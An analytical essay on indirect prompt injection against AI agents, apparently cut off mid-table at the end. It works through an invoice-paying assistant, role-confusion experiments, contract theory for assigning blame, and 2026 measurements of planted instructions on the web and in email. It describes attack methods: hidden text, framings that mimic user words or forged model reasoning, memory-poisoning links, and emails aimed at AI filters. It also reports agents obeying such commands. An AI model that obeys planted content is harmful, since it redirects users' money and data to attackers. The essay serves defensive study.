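# Untrusted third-party content as an attack route into AI models, and who answers for it

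## How can someone who is neither user nor provider give a model instructions?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, a program that generates text and takes instructions in ordinary language. The attacker puts instructions in a web page, shared document or email that the model will later read while doing a task for someone else, so they never have to type anything into the software. If the attack succeeds, the model carries out those instructions as though they had come from the person it is working for. The danger has grown as companies have turned chatbots into agents, which are models that can use tools to send email, run code or make payments. Someone then has to answer for what the agent did, and the attacker usually can't be held to account.

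Four parties are involved in any such case. The provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and offers access to it. The integrator, also called the developer, operator or deployer, builds an application on the model. The user is the person or organisation on whose behalf the application acts. The third-party author wrote or altered some of the content that the model reads, and is an attacker only if they mean to hijack the model. Almost everyone who has published a web page is a third-party author in this sense, and hardly any of them are attackers.

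Agreements link the provider, the integrator and the user. An integrator has to accept the provider's usage policies. By accepting them, it takes on responsibility for appropriate use of the model on its own platform, according to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's published account of how its models should behave. Users accept the integrator's terms of service, or the provider's if the provider runs the application. The third-party author has accepted no such agreement and may not know that a model will read the text.

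Suppose a small firm handles its supplier bills with an assistant that a software company built on a provider's model. The assistant can read the firm's inbox and pay invoices from the firm's bank account. An email arrives that looks like a regular supplier's invoice, but it contains an instruction, meant for the assistant rather than a human reader, to change the payee to an account that an attacker controls. The firm is the user, the software company is the integrator, and whoever wrote the instruction is the third-party author. The real supplier has a sales agreement with the firm, but it covers goods and prices, not what a model may do when it reads an email. The provider and the integrator have never heard of the supplier.

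### From the inbox to the payment

The application fetches the email as part of a loop, so nobody at the firm has to paste it in. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's counterpart to Anthropic's document, describes this loop in detail. The model's input is a conversation, which is a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source: "system" for the provider, "developer" for the integrator, "user" for the user, "assistant" for the model's own earlier output and "tool" for whatever a program returns. For the invoice assistant, the loop runs roughly as follows.

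1. The application sends the model a developer message, which explains the job and lists the available tools (here a mailbox search and a payment function), together with the firm's request to pay this week's bills.
2. The model generates a message addressed to the mailbox tool.
3. The application runs the search and appends the result, emails and all, to the conversation as a new message with the role "tool".
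4. The application passes the whole lengthened conversation back to the model, which generates its next message. That may be another tool call, such as a payment, or a final reply that hands control back.

The planted line enters at the third step and takes effect at the fourth. A model's context window is the text it can take in at once, and anything in the window can influence what the model generates next. The application puts the email there because the assistant cannot pay the right amount unless the invoice influences what it does. In a 2025 account of its own defences, Microsoft also says that any text in a model's input can influence its output. It treats an injection as a vulnerability only when that influence has a security impact, for instance when the model sends the user's data to the attacker or acts with the user's credentials.

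Simpler applications have no loop. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the application adds the page's text to the request and sends both to the model as one input. Plain text is enough for an attack, and the attacker can hide it from human readers.

### The user as victim

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea that a prompt injection could come from someone other than the user. The term "prompt injection" was then less than a year old, and it mostly meant users getting a chatbot to drop its developer's instructions in their own session. Greshake and colleagues tested their attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. Bing's sidebar could read whatever page the user had open, and invisible text on that page was enough to steer it. An attacker could leave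 instructions where a search would find them or send them directly to the target, for example by email. The researchers argued that when an application retrieves outside text, processing that text is close to running a stranger's code.

A jailbreak is a different kind of attack, although the two can be worded alike. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break the provider's rules, for example by giving out dangerous information. That user typically has an account and has accepted terms, and the provider can suspend the account. Microsoft distinguishes direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, from indirect attacks, in which the user is the victim. The sender of the invoice email has no account to suspend and never agreed to the provider's terms.

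Safeguards against jailbreaks also work poorly against the indirect attack, because they mostly target requests that are harmful whoever makes them. Paying invoices is the assistant's job, and it should change the payee if the firm's owner asks, but not if a stranger asks in order to steal the money. Preventing the theft therefore depends on whether the model can tell who the request came from.

### One sequence of tokens

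OpenAI's Model Spec gives tool messages no authority, so the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking message delegates authority to them. That is the intended behaviour, but OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, in part because no training process can cover every situation that arises in real use.

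Before a conversation reaches the model, software converts it, including the role labels, into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, in the same way whether those tokens came from the integrator, the firm or the author of an email.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack that dates from the 1990s. In SQL injection, a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a command for its database, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command. SQL injection is now rare. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David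 C warns security staff not to expect the same cure for prompt injection, because a model has no separate channel for data. Developers can mark the data as data, or train the model to put instructions ahead of anything in the data that resembles one, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between the two. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, that organisations should reduce its likelihood and impact, and that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

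This argument rests on how models are built, and does not establish how often a given model will follow a planted instruction. Training has reduced that rate. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about the attack since 2022 and distrusts defences that rely on AI, acknowledged in June 2026 that the laboratories' training does appear to make the attack much harder, after some 6,000 attempts by email had failed to get a secret out of one assistant. He added that these failures did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. Training makes prompt injection rarer but does not rule it out the way parameterised queries rule out SQL injection, a difference that matters in practice to a firm whose assistant can empty its bank account.

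### Style in place of a label

If the labels do not settle who wrote a piece of text, something else must, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for it inside the models in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in each of five role labels, and trained a simple classifier, called a "role probe", to tell from a model's internal activations which label surrounded a given token. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the differences caused by the labels. The researchers then applied it to conversations whose labels they had altered.

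In a short exchange about gardening, the probe gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed all the labels, and 85% when they relabelled the whole conversation as the user's words. They then relabelled text in a user's style as tool output, using 200 real conversations and four models. The probe still gave this text a 76–88% probability of being the user's, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. The planted line in the supplier's email is in the same position, since it sounds like a request from the firm but is labelled as a tool result.

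Agents tend to obey a hidden command more often when they misread it as user text. Ye and colleagues put the same command, to send a private file to an outside server, in 212 different framings, hid these in web pages and had an agent summarise the pages. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time in the group that the probe scored as least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group it scored as most like it. Framings that attributed the command to the user were about a quarter of the set but made up all of the top 5% of the probe's scores.

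Another experiment used text that imitated a model's private reasoning. Planted commands without this text succeeded against an agent at most 2% of the time on every model but one. Adding the forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. In a parallel test on chat requests, absurd justifications worked about as well as sensible ones (60% and 63%). Rewording the forged reasoning to keep its argument but remove its characteristic style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

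Ye and colleagues infer that models resist injections by recognising familiar attacks rather than by registering where text came from, and that defenders will therefore keep chasing new phrasings. Their evidence for this mechanism is strong for the models they tested. But a probe needs access to a model's internals, so they could run it only on four openly available models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 may work differently inside. An attack can also fail even when the model misreads its source. Three in ten of the commands that looked most like user text still failed. A model might represent the supplier's email as the firm's own words and still refuse to change the payee because the request looks like fraud. However, the researchers point out that a model that relies on suspicion has to be suspicious of its real user too. In this example, it might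 also refuse when the firm really does want to change a payee.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests dropping the comparison with SQL in favour of an older one, the confused deputy. A program becomes a confused deputy when someone less privileged gets it to use its privileges for them. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, took the name from what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also collected usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the place for the notes, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the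 bills.

Hardy asked who was to blame and had trouble finding anyone. The code that wrote the notes was originally correct. It became wrong when somebody gave the compiler its extra permission, even though the code itself had not changed. The compiler then held authority from both the customer and the company, and could not specify which it was using. Checking file names would have blocked legitimate requests, and the check would have needed revision with every new sensitive file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and also carries the right to write to it, so that a customer's request could use only the customer's own rights.

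The invoice assistant is in the compiler's place. Its power to pay comes from the firm, and the name of the payee comes from an email. Two things have got worse since Tymshare. Hardy's customer was at least a customer, with an account. And programmers could rebuild the compiler to keep its two authorities apart, whereas a model that goes by style has nothing dependable to attach them to, which is why David C calls models "inherently confusable". (The application around the model is ordinary software, and there Hardy's remedy may still have some use.)

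Hardy's question about blame also applies here, since each party can claim that its own part worked. The provider supplied a model that follows instructions, the integrator connected a mailbox and a payment function that both work as they should, and the firm only asked the assistant to pay its bills. Engineers can divide obligations within such a system using assume-guarantee contracts, which are specifications, not legal agreements, of what a component must do if its surroundings behave as assumed. A safety case covers the whole system. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Whoever writes either one for the invoice assistant must state their assumptions about the emails.

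## What does an assume-guarantee contract say about input that nobody vouches for?

Assume-guarantee contracts come from industries in which one company builds a product out of parts that other companies design. A carmaker may buy brakes, radar and engine controls from suppliers who never see inside one another's parts, and it often discovers a mismatch only when it puts them together. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, a monograph that unifies the theory's many versions, identify missing information about the conditions in which a part will have to work as a recurrent cause of such failures. They propose making designers write those conditions down, so that an identifiable party is responsible for each part. They see contracts as a technical counterpart to the legal agreements between the companies. The provider and the integrator of an AI application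 are in much the same position as the supplier and the carmaker.

### Runs, assumptions and guarantees

The theory's basic unit is the run, a complete record of one use of the system, including which emails arrive, what the model proposes and what the application pays. A component is the set of runs it allows. Connecting two components leaves only the runs that both allow, the intersection of the two sets.

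A contract for a component is a pair (A, G). The assumption A is the set of runs in which the component's environment, meaning everything outside the component that can affect it, behaves as the designer expects. The guarantee G is the set of runs in which the component does what the designer promised. A component M satisfies the contract when A ∩ M ⊆ G, so every run of M that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. An environment E is admissible when E ⊆ A.

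We can describe the invoice assistant with three sets of runs. Let *c* (for "clean") be the runs in which no planted instruction reaches the model, *p* (for "proposal") the runs in which the model proposes only authorised payments, and *s* (for "safe") the runs in which the application pays only authorised payees. Suppose the provider's contract for the model assumes *c* and guarantees *p*, and the integrator's contract for the application, the ordinary software around the model, assumes *p* and guarantees *s*.

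The condition A ∩ M ⊆ G puts no limit on what a component does in runs outside A. Engineers make this explicit by saturating the contract, which means replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of runs that break the assumption. The model's guarantee becomes *p* ∪ ¬*c*, which holds if the model proposes only authorised payments or the content was not clean. Saturation changes neither the components that satisfy a contract nor the admissible environments, as *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) sets out, so the original contract already exempted runs outside A.

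One contract refines another when it accepts every environment the other accepts and promises at least as much (A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G). If a new model's contract refines the old one's, the integrator can switch models without rechecking the application. If the new model did better on clean emails but also assumed that all emails were in English, its contract would not refine the old one's.

Composition gives the contract of the assembled system. For two saturated contracts (A1, G1) and (A2, G2), it is the pair

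G = G1 ∩ G2

A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2)

The first line collects the promises. The second starts with A1 ∩ A2, since the outside world has to suit both components, and adds the runs outside G1 ∩ G2, which cannot occur if both components satisfy their contracts. It adds these runs because each component is also part of the other's surroundings and may already supply some of what the other needs, as Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) pointed out in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the result as the strongest contract that a system satisfies when its components meet theirs individually. This lets companies work separately. In *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023) describe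 a company that builds one component and orders the other from a supplier, knowing from the contracts alone that the two together will meet the specification.

### The invoice worked through

For the invoice assistant, the saturated guarantees are G1 = *p* ∪ ¬*c* and G2 = *s* ∪ ¬*p*. The runs outside G1 ∩ G2 are those in which the model breaks its guarantee (*c* ∩ ¬*p*) and those in which the application breaks its own (*p* ∩ ¬*s*). The assumption of the composite is therefore

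A = (*c* ∩ *p*) ∪ (*c* ∩ ¬*p*) ∪ (*p* ∩ ¬*s*) = *c* ∪ (*p* ∩ ¬*s*)

The first two terms add up to *c*. The last term is a leftover: it holds the runs in which the model proposes only authorised payments and the application still pays the wrong account, which an application that satisfies its contract never does. It disappears once the model's proposals, which are internal to the assistant, drop out of the description. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone's rule for hiding an internal variable keeps a run in the assumption only if it would belong there whatever the model proposed, and keeps it in the guarantee if it would belong there for at least one proposal. What remains is the contract

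(*c*, *s* ∪ ¬*c*)

The assistant pays only authorised payees, provided that the content is clean. The model's guarantee satisfies the application's assumption, but nothing guarantees the model's own assumption that the content is clean. The whole assistant therefore still depends on that assumption, which concerns emails written by strangers.

When the email with the attacker's account number arrives, the model proposes the payment and the application makes it. The model's assumption has failed, so the model satisfies its contract whatever it proposes. The proposal is unauthorised, so the application's assumption has also failed, and the application satisfies its contract whatever it pays. The assembled assistant satisfies the composite contract for the same reason. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Money can reach the wrong account in four ways, and this is the only one in which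 the contracts don't show who is at fault.

| Content that reaches the model | Payments that the model proposes | Component that broke its guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Authorised only | Application |
| Clean | At least one unauthorised | Model |
| Hostile | Authorised only | Application |
| Hostile | At least one unauthorised | None |

The last row represents the theft. The environment there is inadmissible under the formalism, but "the environment" is not a party. It includes the attacker, the mail service that delivered the message and perhaps a real supplier whose account the attacker has taken over. None of them took on an obligation under the contract, and the designers cannot impose one. *Contract Theories*, a set of lecture slides by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), states as a ground rule that components cannot constrain their environment.

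The exemption also extends over time. In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) had a language model write the controller for a simulated warehouse robot. They counted a failure against a component only if the component's assumption had held at every moment up to the failure. Under that rule, one hostile email would excuse the invoice model's later failures for the rest of the run. If the model ignores the planted instruction but misreads a genuine invoice an hour later, the mistake does not count against it. The provider could write a separate assumption for each payment, but the context window may hold dozens of emails at once, and any of them can influence any payment.

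The robot could also fail even if every part met its specification. Its camera and laser scanner locate a person accurately only while the robot turns slowly, and if the controller's designer didn't know about this limit, the controller might turn the robot too fast. This is easy to fix by adding the limit to the controller's contract, because the controller decides how fast the robot turns. The same fix won't work for the invoice assistant, because none of its components controls what strangers write.

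Researchers who generate programs automatically from specifications ran into vacuous satisfaction too. A program can satisfy "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold" by forcing its surroundings to break the assumptions. If an invoice assistant broke them by opening the spam folder on its own initiative, it would no longer have to meet its guarantees. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) therefore argues that, beyond satisfying this formula, a system should meet its guarantees as well as it can even when the assumptions fail, and should help its surroundings meet the assumptions where possible.

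The theory has room for such demands, because one component can have several contracts. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone's example is a control unit with a monitoring unit behind it. One contract covers normal operation and assumes that the control unit works. Another relies on the monitoring unit to stop a dangerous output if the control unit fails. Together they assume only that the two units never fail at the same time. For the invoice assistant, a second contract might require that it pay no new payee when the content is hostile. Some component would still have to be capable of keeping that promise. (Contract systems built for agents, such as the one that Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present, at least report a failed assumption separately from a broken guarantee.)

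### Four repairs

The theft takes three steps: hostile text reaches the model, the model proposes an unauthorised payment, and the application makes the payment. There are four possible repairs. A contract can rule out any one of the three steps, which rules out the theft. If no contract does, the theft remains possible, and a party can only agree to accept responsibility for it.

The provider can drop the assumption from the model's contract, which then guarantees *p* in all runs. When this contract is composed with the application's, the resulting assistant assumes nothing about the content it receives. The new model contract refines the old one, so the integrator has nothing to change. The provider takes on much more responsibility, because its model now breaks its contract whenever a planted instruction produces an unauthorised proposal.

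A filter in front of the model can discharge the assumption instead, and the algebra gives the filter's contract. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli give a formula for the quotient, which is the least demanding contract a missing component can meet for an existing system to reach a target. For a target (A, G) and an existing contract (A′, G′), the quotient assumes A ∩ G′ and guarantees (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′). Here the target is to pay only authorised payees in all runs, and the existing contract is (*c*, *s* ∪ ¬*c*). The quotient's guarantee is then (*s* ∩ *c*) ∪ (*c* ∩ ¬*s*), which equals *c*. The filter must therefore deliver clean content, and it may assume that the rest of the assistant keeps to its contract.

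In Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone's version of the theory, a component can make promises only about the values it sets itself, and can only state assumptions about everything else. A contract in which the filter promised that incoming email would be clean would therefore be inconsistent, but the filter can make a promise about the text it passes on. It can keep that promise without controlling what strangers send. A filter that deleted every email would also keep it, so a usable contract must also guarantee that genuine invoices get through.

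The integrator can make the application's guarantee independent of how the model reads the email. For example, the application might pay only accounts that the firm has approved in advance, whatever the model proposes. Its contract then guarantees *s* in all runs. The composite of this contract and the model's original one still formally assumes clean content, because the model's contract does, but the payment guarantee no longer depends on that assumption. The integrator can express this more neatly by giving the model a contract that assumes nothing and guarantees nothing, which treats the model's proposals as no more trustworthy than the emails. The composite then guarantees *s* in every run and assumes nothing.

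Alternatively, the contracts can stay as they are while a named party accepts responsibility for the remaining assumption. For instance, the firm might agree to bear the loss if a hostile email gets through. This changes neither the sets of runs nor the possibility of the theft.

Designers can also split the work, for example by having the application check large payments and leaving small ones to the model. Every run that would have ended in theft still has to fail at one of the same three steps, or someone has to accept the theft.

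### Friendly and hostile environments

Whether two components are compatible depends on which environments count. De Alfaro and Henzinger's interface automata are diagrams that show, for each state of a component, which inputs it can accept and which outputs it can send. If a component cannot accept some input in a given state, its designer is assuming that nobody will send that input then. To combine two components, an engineer draws their joint diagram and marks as an error every state in which one component sends something the other cannot accept. The engineer then deletes every state from which the pair could reach an error by its own moves. The components are compatible if the starting state remains.

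Lüttgen and Vogler (2013), in *Richer Interface Automata with Optimistic and Pessimistic Compatibility*, call this view of compatibility optimistic because it accepts a pair of components with reachable errors as long as some environment would avoid those errors. A rival, pessimistic school allows far fewer components to be composed.

On the optimistic view, the parts of the invoice assistant are compatible because they would avoid the error if the inbox never received a hostile email. The composite then requires whoever uses it to provide such an inbox. Henzinger's lecture slides, *Interface-based Design 3*, illustrate this kind of requirement with a division routine whose caller must not supply a zero. This is reasonable inside a program, because another programmer writes the caller and can read the requirement. For the assistant, the requirement falls on the people who send the emails,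 who will never see it. A pessimist would reject the design because anyone who knows the firm's address can cause the error.

Under a stricter standard, which Kupferman and Vardi (1999) define in *Robust satisfaction*, a system robustly satisfies a property when its composition with every environment satisfies that property. Their example is a cash machine that accepts deposits and pays out withdrawals. An engineer who checks the machine on its own will find that it can always take in money later, but it never takes in any if its customers only make withdrawals.

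Properties that forbid something in every run are easier to check. An environment can restrict what a system does but cannot add behaviour that the system did not already allow, so Kupferman and Vardi conclude that an ordinary check of the system, with its inputs left open, is enough for every environment. "Never pay an unauthorised payee" is a property of this kind. For the invoice assistant, satisfying it robustly means having a contract whose assumption is all runs, which the first three repairs provide and the fourth does not. Paying the firm's genuine bills is more like the cash machine taking in money, because no repair will get a bill paid if the inbox contains only hostile email.

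### Secrets and pairs of runs

The invoice assistant can also read the firm's confidential email, and an attacker may want information instead of money. Contracts of the form (A, G) cannot fully express the requirement to keep a secret, because they classify each run separately as acceptable or unacceptable, and a single run may not show whether the system has leaked anything.

*Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) shows how a component can satisfy a guarantee and still leak a secret. Its example is a circuit with a public input, a secret input and one output, each a single bit. For a user without privileges, the output must depend only on the public bit. Suppose the designer writes a guarantee that permits exactly the runs in which the output equals the public bit. There are four such runs, one for each combination of inputs. A component that produces only two of them,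 the one in which both inputs are 1 and the one in which both are 0, satisfies the guarantee because each of its runs is permitted. But its output also always equals the secret bit, so anyone who sees the output learns the secret.

The designer wanted non-interference, which means that any two runs that start out the same in everything an unprivileged user can see must also finish the same in everything that user can see. Properties that compare runs in this way are called hyperproperties, and refuting this one takes two runs. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) lists symmetry and robustness among other examples. The 2021 paper extends contracts to cover hyperproperties by replacing sets of runs with sets of components, so that a guarantee can refer to everything a component might do.

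For the firm, the difference shows up after an incident. One line in the payment log is enough to establish that money went to the wrong account. Some leaks are just as plain, such as when the assistant emails a bank statement to a stranger. But if the assistant answers a supplier's question about payment dates in words that depend on how much money the firm has, no single reply reveals the leak. An investigator would have to rerun the assistant with the same question and a different bank balance, then compare the replies.

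The same comparison lets us define hijacking fairly exactly. An email hijacks a payment if adding the planted instruction to it changes who gets paid. But a designer cannot simply require that the email have no influence on the payment, because the amount on a genuine invoice should affect what the firm pays.

### Guarantees that hold most of the time

A provider might prefer to promise that the model proposes only authorised payments in, say, 99% of runs. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) is an early extension of the theory to probabilities. Such a promise at least allows for the model's failures, but it makes fault much harder to locate. The firm may have suffered only one theft, which is consistent with a guarantee that allows a 1% failure rate. To show a breach, it would need records of many comparable runs.

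A percentage in a contract also has to refer to a particular population of runs. Damera and colleagues note that sampled runs cannot establish that a component satisfies its contract in every run. Their tests bound the probability of a violation only under the operating distribution, the mix of situations the component meets in use, and an attacker can change that mix. Ye and colleagues' agent obeyed hidden commands far more often when these resembled a user's words, so its failure rate depends heavily on who writes the commands. A contract with a percentage in it therefore needs another assumption, that attackers will write much as the testers did, and no component guarantees that either.

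Combining percentages also takes care. If the model breaks its guarantee in at most 1% of runs and the application breaks its own in at most 1%, the assistant as a whole breaks at least one guarantee in at most 2%, however the failures are related. Safeguards in series are harder to judge because the result depends on how their failures are related. Suppose a filter misses 5% of hostile emails and the model would obey 5% of hostile emails. If the two failures are independent, 0.25% of attacks succeed. If the model obeys exactly the emails that the filter misses, 5% succeed, and an attacker has every reason to look for such emails. Attackers also benefit from repeated attempts. If each email has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63%.

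### Duty, fault and payment

People use "responsible" to mean at least three different things, and the contracts deal with two of them. One is a duty to prevent, which exists before anything goes wrong. Contracts assign this duty through their guarantees, so whoever supplies a component has to make sure that it stays within G whenever A holds. The other is fault, which falls on the component whose guarantee was broken in a particular run. No component is at fault for the theft, because no contract gave any component a duty to prevent it. A component can also be at fault when there is no loss. For example, a model that proposes an unauthorised payment after reading clean content has broken its guarantee, even if the application blocks the payment.

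The contract algebra has no term for the duty to pay, which determines who bears the loss. A set of runs can record that money went to the wrong account, but it does not determine who must replace it. An insurer pays for losses it neither caused nor had a duty to prevent, while a company at fault may owe little because its agreement with the customer limits its liability.

The difference between a duty to prevent and a duty to pay matters most for the fourth repair. If the firm accepts the residual assumption as a duty to prevent, it is promising that the content will be clean. It cannot promise that about email from strangers, so it would have to put a filter between the inbox and the model, which is the second repair. A duty to pay requires no control over the email, and the provider, the integrator and the firm could assign it in their existing agreements.

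## Can a contract assume that third-party content is harmless?

The simplest option is to keep the residual assumption that content is clean, which the invoice model's contract already makes. Nearly every web page and email is harmless to a model, and measurements from 2026 support this, at least for the open web. But a provider cannot use that to justify the assumption for an inbox that anyone can write to.

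### Counts from the open web

Only one of the 2026 measurements gives a usable rate. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The pages made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers reviewed the 27,860 matches, partly by hand, and confirmed 12,075 as instructions meant for a machine. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one in every 124,000 searched. The rejected matches included tutorials, news articles and code examples that only discussed the attack.

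Khodayari and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound. A phrase search misses unusual wording, disguised text, most other languages and anything inside an image. Common Crawl omits much of the content behind logins, and a site can show its planted text only to AI agents. But the count also includes many instructions that would do a user little harm. The team added instructions from two databases of internet-facing servers, which brought the collection to 15,387, and only 13 of those were meant to extract secrets.

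Google also searched Common Crawl, in monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and finished with human review. Most of what it found came from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks, and there were few attempts to steal data. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. The scan missed most social media and any phrasing that was not on Google's list.

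*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on telemetry, the data that the company collects from its own systems. It describes twelve cases, including pages that tried to make an agent buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to an attacker's account. The most common aim was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderators (9.5%). Unit 42 gives no sample size or period, so these shares cannot be turned into a rate. Its telemetry would also miss anything its detectors did not recognise. Plainly visible text made up 37.8% of the delivery methods it recorded, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found that 87% of the instructions they found were invisible to human readers. The gap suggests that each team's results depend heavily on where it looked.

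Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten verified cases that the company found on live sites using a few trigger phrases. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint took templates shared between domains as a sign of organised tooling.

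The highest figure is a share of prompts, not pages. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that detections of long malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts that the security company observed in May. Check Point regards the rise as consistent with indirect injection becoming an operational threat, because attacks carried in documents and tool output tend to be long. But length is a weak proxy, since a long jailbreak pasted in by a user would presumably count and an instruction in a short email would not. The company gives neither a sample size nor a definition of "long". False alarms also matter at such low rates, because a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 200 would account for half of a 1% rate.

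Microsoft reviewed only the links to AI assistants in emails. Over 60 days, it found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. The links were typically behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's published search queries look for words such as "remember" and "trusted" in the links, so they would miss paraphrases and any instructions on the page itself. Microsoft counted prompts, not emails or clicks, so its figures again can't be used to calculate a rate. Because these prompts enter the conversation as the user's own message, even a model that distinguished roles perfectly would give them the user's authority.

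### Marketers, applicants and thieves

Few of the people behind these instructions are criminals. Every company that Microsoft identified was a real business, and free tools made the buttons easy to add. Site operators placed 80.6% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed in the Common Crawl data. Most of the rest were in material that other people supplied to a platform, such as job postings, and only 1.8% were in comments and similar user posts.

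Many site owners want to keep AI agents away. In the full collection, 4,093 instructions told machines not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a telltale word. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to make a model produce garbage or otherwise disrupt it, and many of these seem to be aimed at scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. Another 1,521 promoted a product, source or person, including 48 meant to get job candidates a high rating from an AI screener. Unit 42 also mentions academics who hid text in their papers to get favourable reviews from AI reviewers. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, traces the method to the white-on-white text that marketers once used to fool search engines, and notes that it has now appeared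 in a US court filing.

Criminals are also developing tools to target AI agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes messages designed to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) recounts a campaign very similar to the invoice example. On 22 October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security saw fake invoices for about $88,000, most of them addressed to financial controllers. The emails had forged reply chains for the human reader and an invisible instruction for any agent that read the mailbox.

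Such attacks on assistants were still unusual a few months earlier. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, wrote in June that almost all the injections Sublime had been seeing tried to make AI security tools pass a malicious email as safe. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use an AI filter to satisfy the assumption that third-party content is harmless, because these attackers target such filters.

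### The same words from different people

Suppose a supplier's bookkeeper emails the firm to say that the supplier has changed banks, and gives the new account number. A thief who has taken over the bookkeeper's mailbox could send the same email with a different number, and the firm couldn't tell from the wording that it was fraudulent.

This is a problem for the contract as well as the filter. If a run records only messages and payments, an honest change of account and a fraudulent one can look the same, so the set *c* of clean runs cannot include one and exclude the other. To state the assumption properly, the contract has to record who was typing, which neither the model nor the application can observe.

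Harmless text can also look like an attack. Recipes and software manuals, for example, consist largely of imperatives. Unit 42's own article opens by telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. Most users would want their agent to obey that instruction, even though it comes from someone they have never met. Google found site owners who told AI systems to add useful context to their summaries. It classed these instructions as benign, but pointed out that the same technique could easily add misinformation.

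Even invisible characters are weak evidence of a hidden prompt. Microsoft built a rule to detect hidden prompts in email by searching for a particular range of these characters. In February 2026 the rule began to pick up a surge of ordinary financial phishing, whose senders were using the characters to get past filters. The Welsh flag emoji also contains characters from that range.

Whether an instruction is hostile can also depend on whose agent reads it. Google describes a site that lures AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Its owner may see this as protection against scrapers, but an assistant looking up opening hours for a customer would get stuck there too. Khodayari and colleagues sort the instructions they found into offensive and defensive, and in both groups nearly every instruction tries to replace the task the agent was given.

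### One in 100,000

A low average rate would be reassuring if hostile items reached their readers at random. Suppose one item in 100,000 is hostile, which is close to the rate Khodayari and colleagues found for web pages. An assistant that reads 5,000 randomly chosen pages a year would have about a 5% chance of meeting a hostile one that year.

Suppose the same rate holds for a mail service with two million mailboxes that each receive 5,000 emails a year. The service handles ten billion emails, 100,000 of them hostile. If attackers sent these at random, about 5% of mailboxes would receive at least one. But attackers who want money will look for mailboxes connected to a payment function. If they pick 1,000 of them and send 100 hostile emails to each, the rate across the service is still one in 100,000, but the rate in the chosen mailboxes is one in 50. The last column of the table is again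 based on an independent 1% chance that each hostile item works.

| | Items read in a year | Hostile items expected | Chance of at least one hostile item | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random browsing | 5,000 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.05% |
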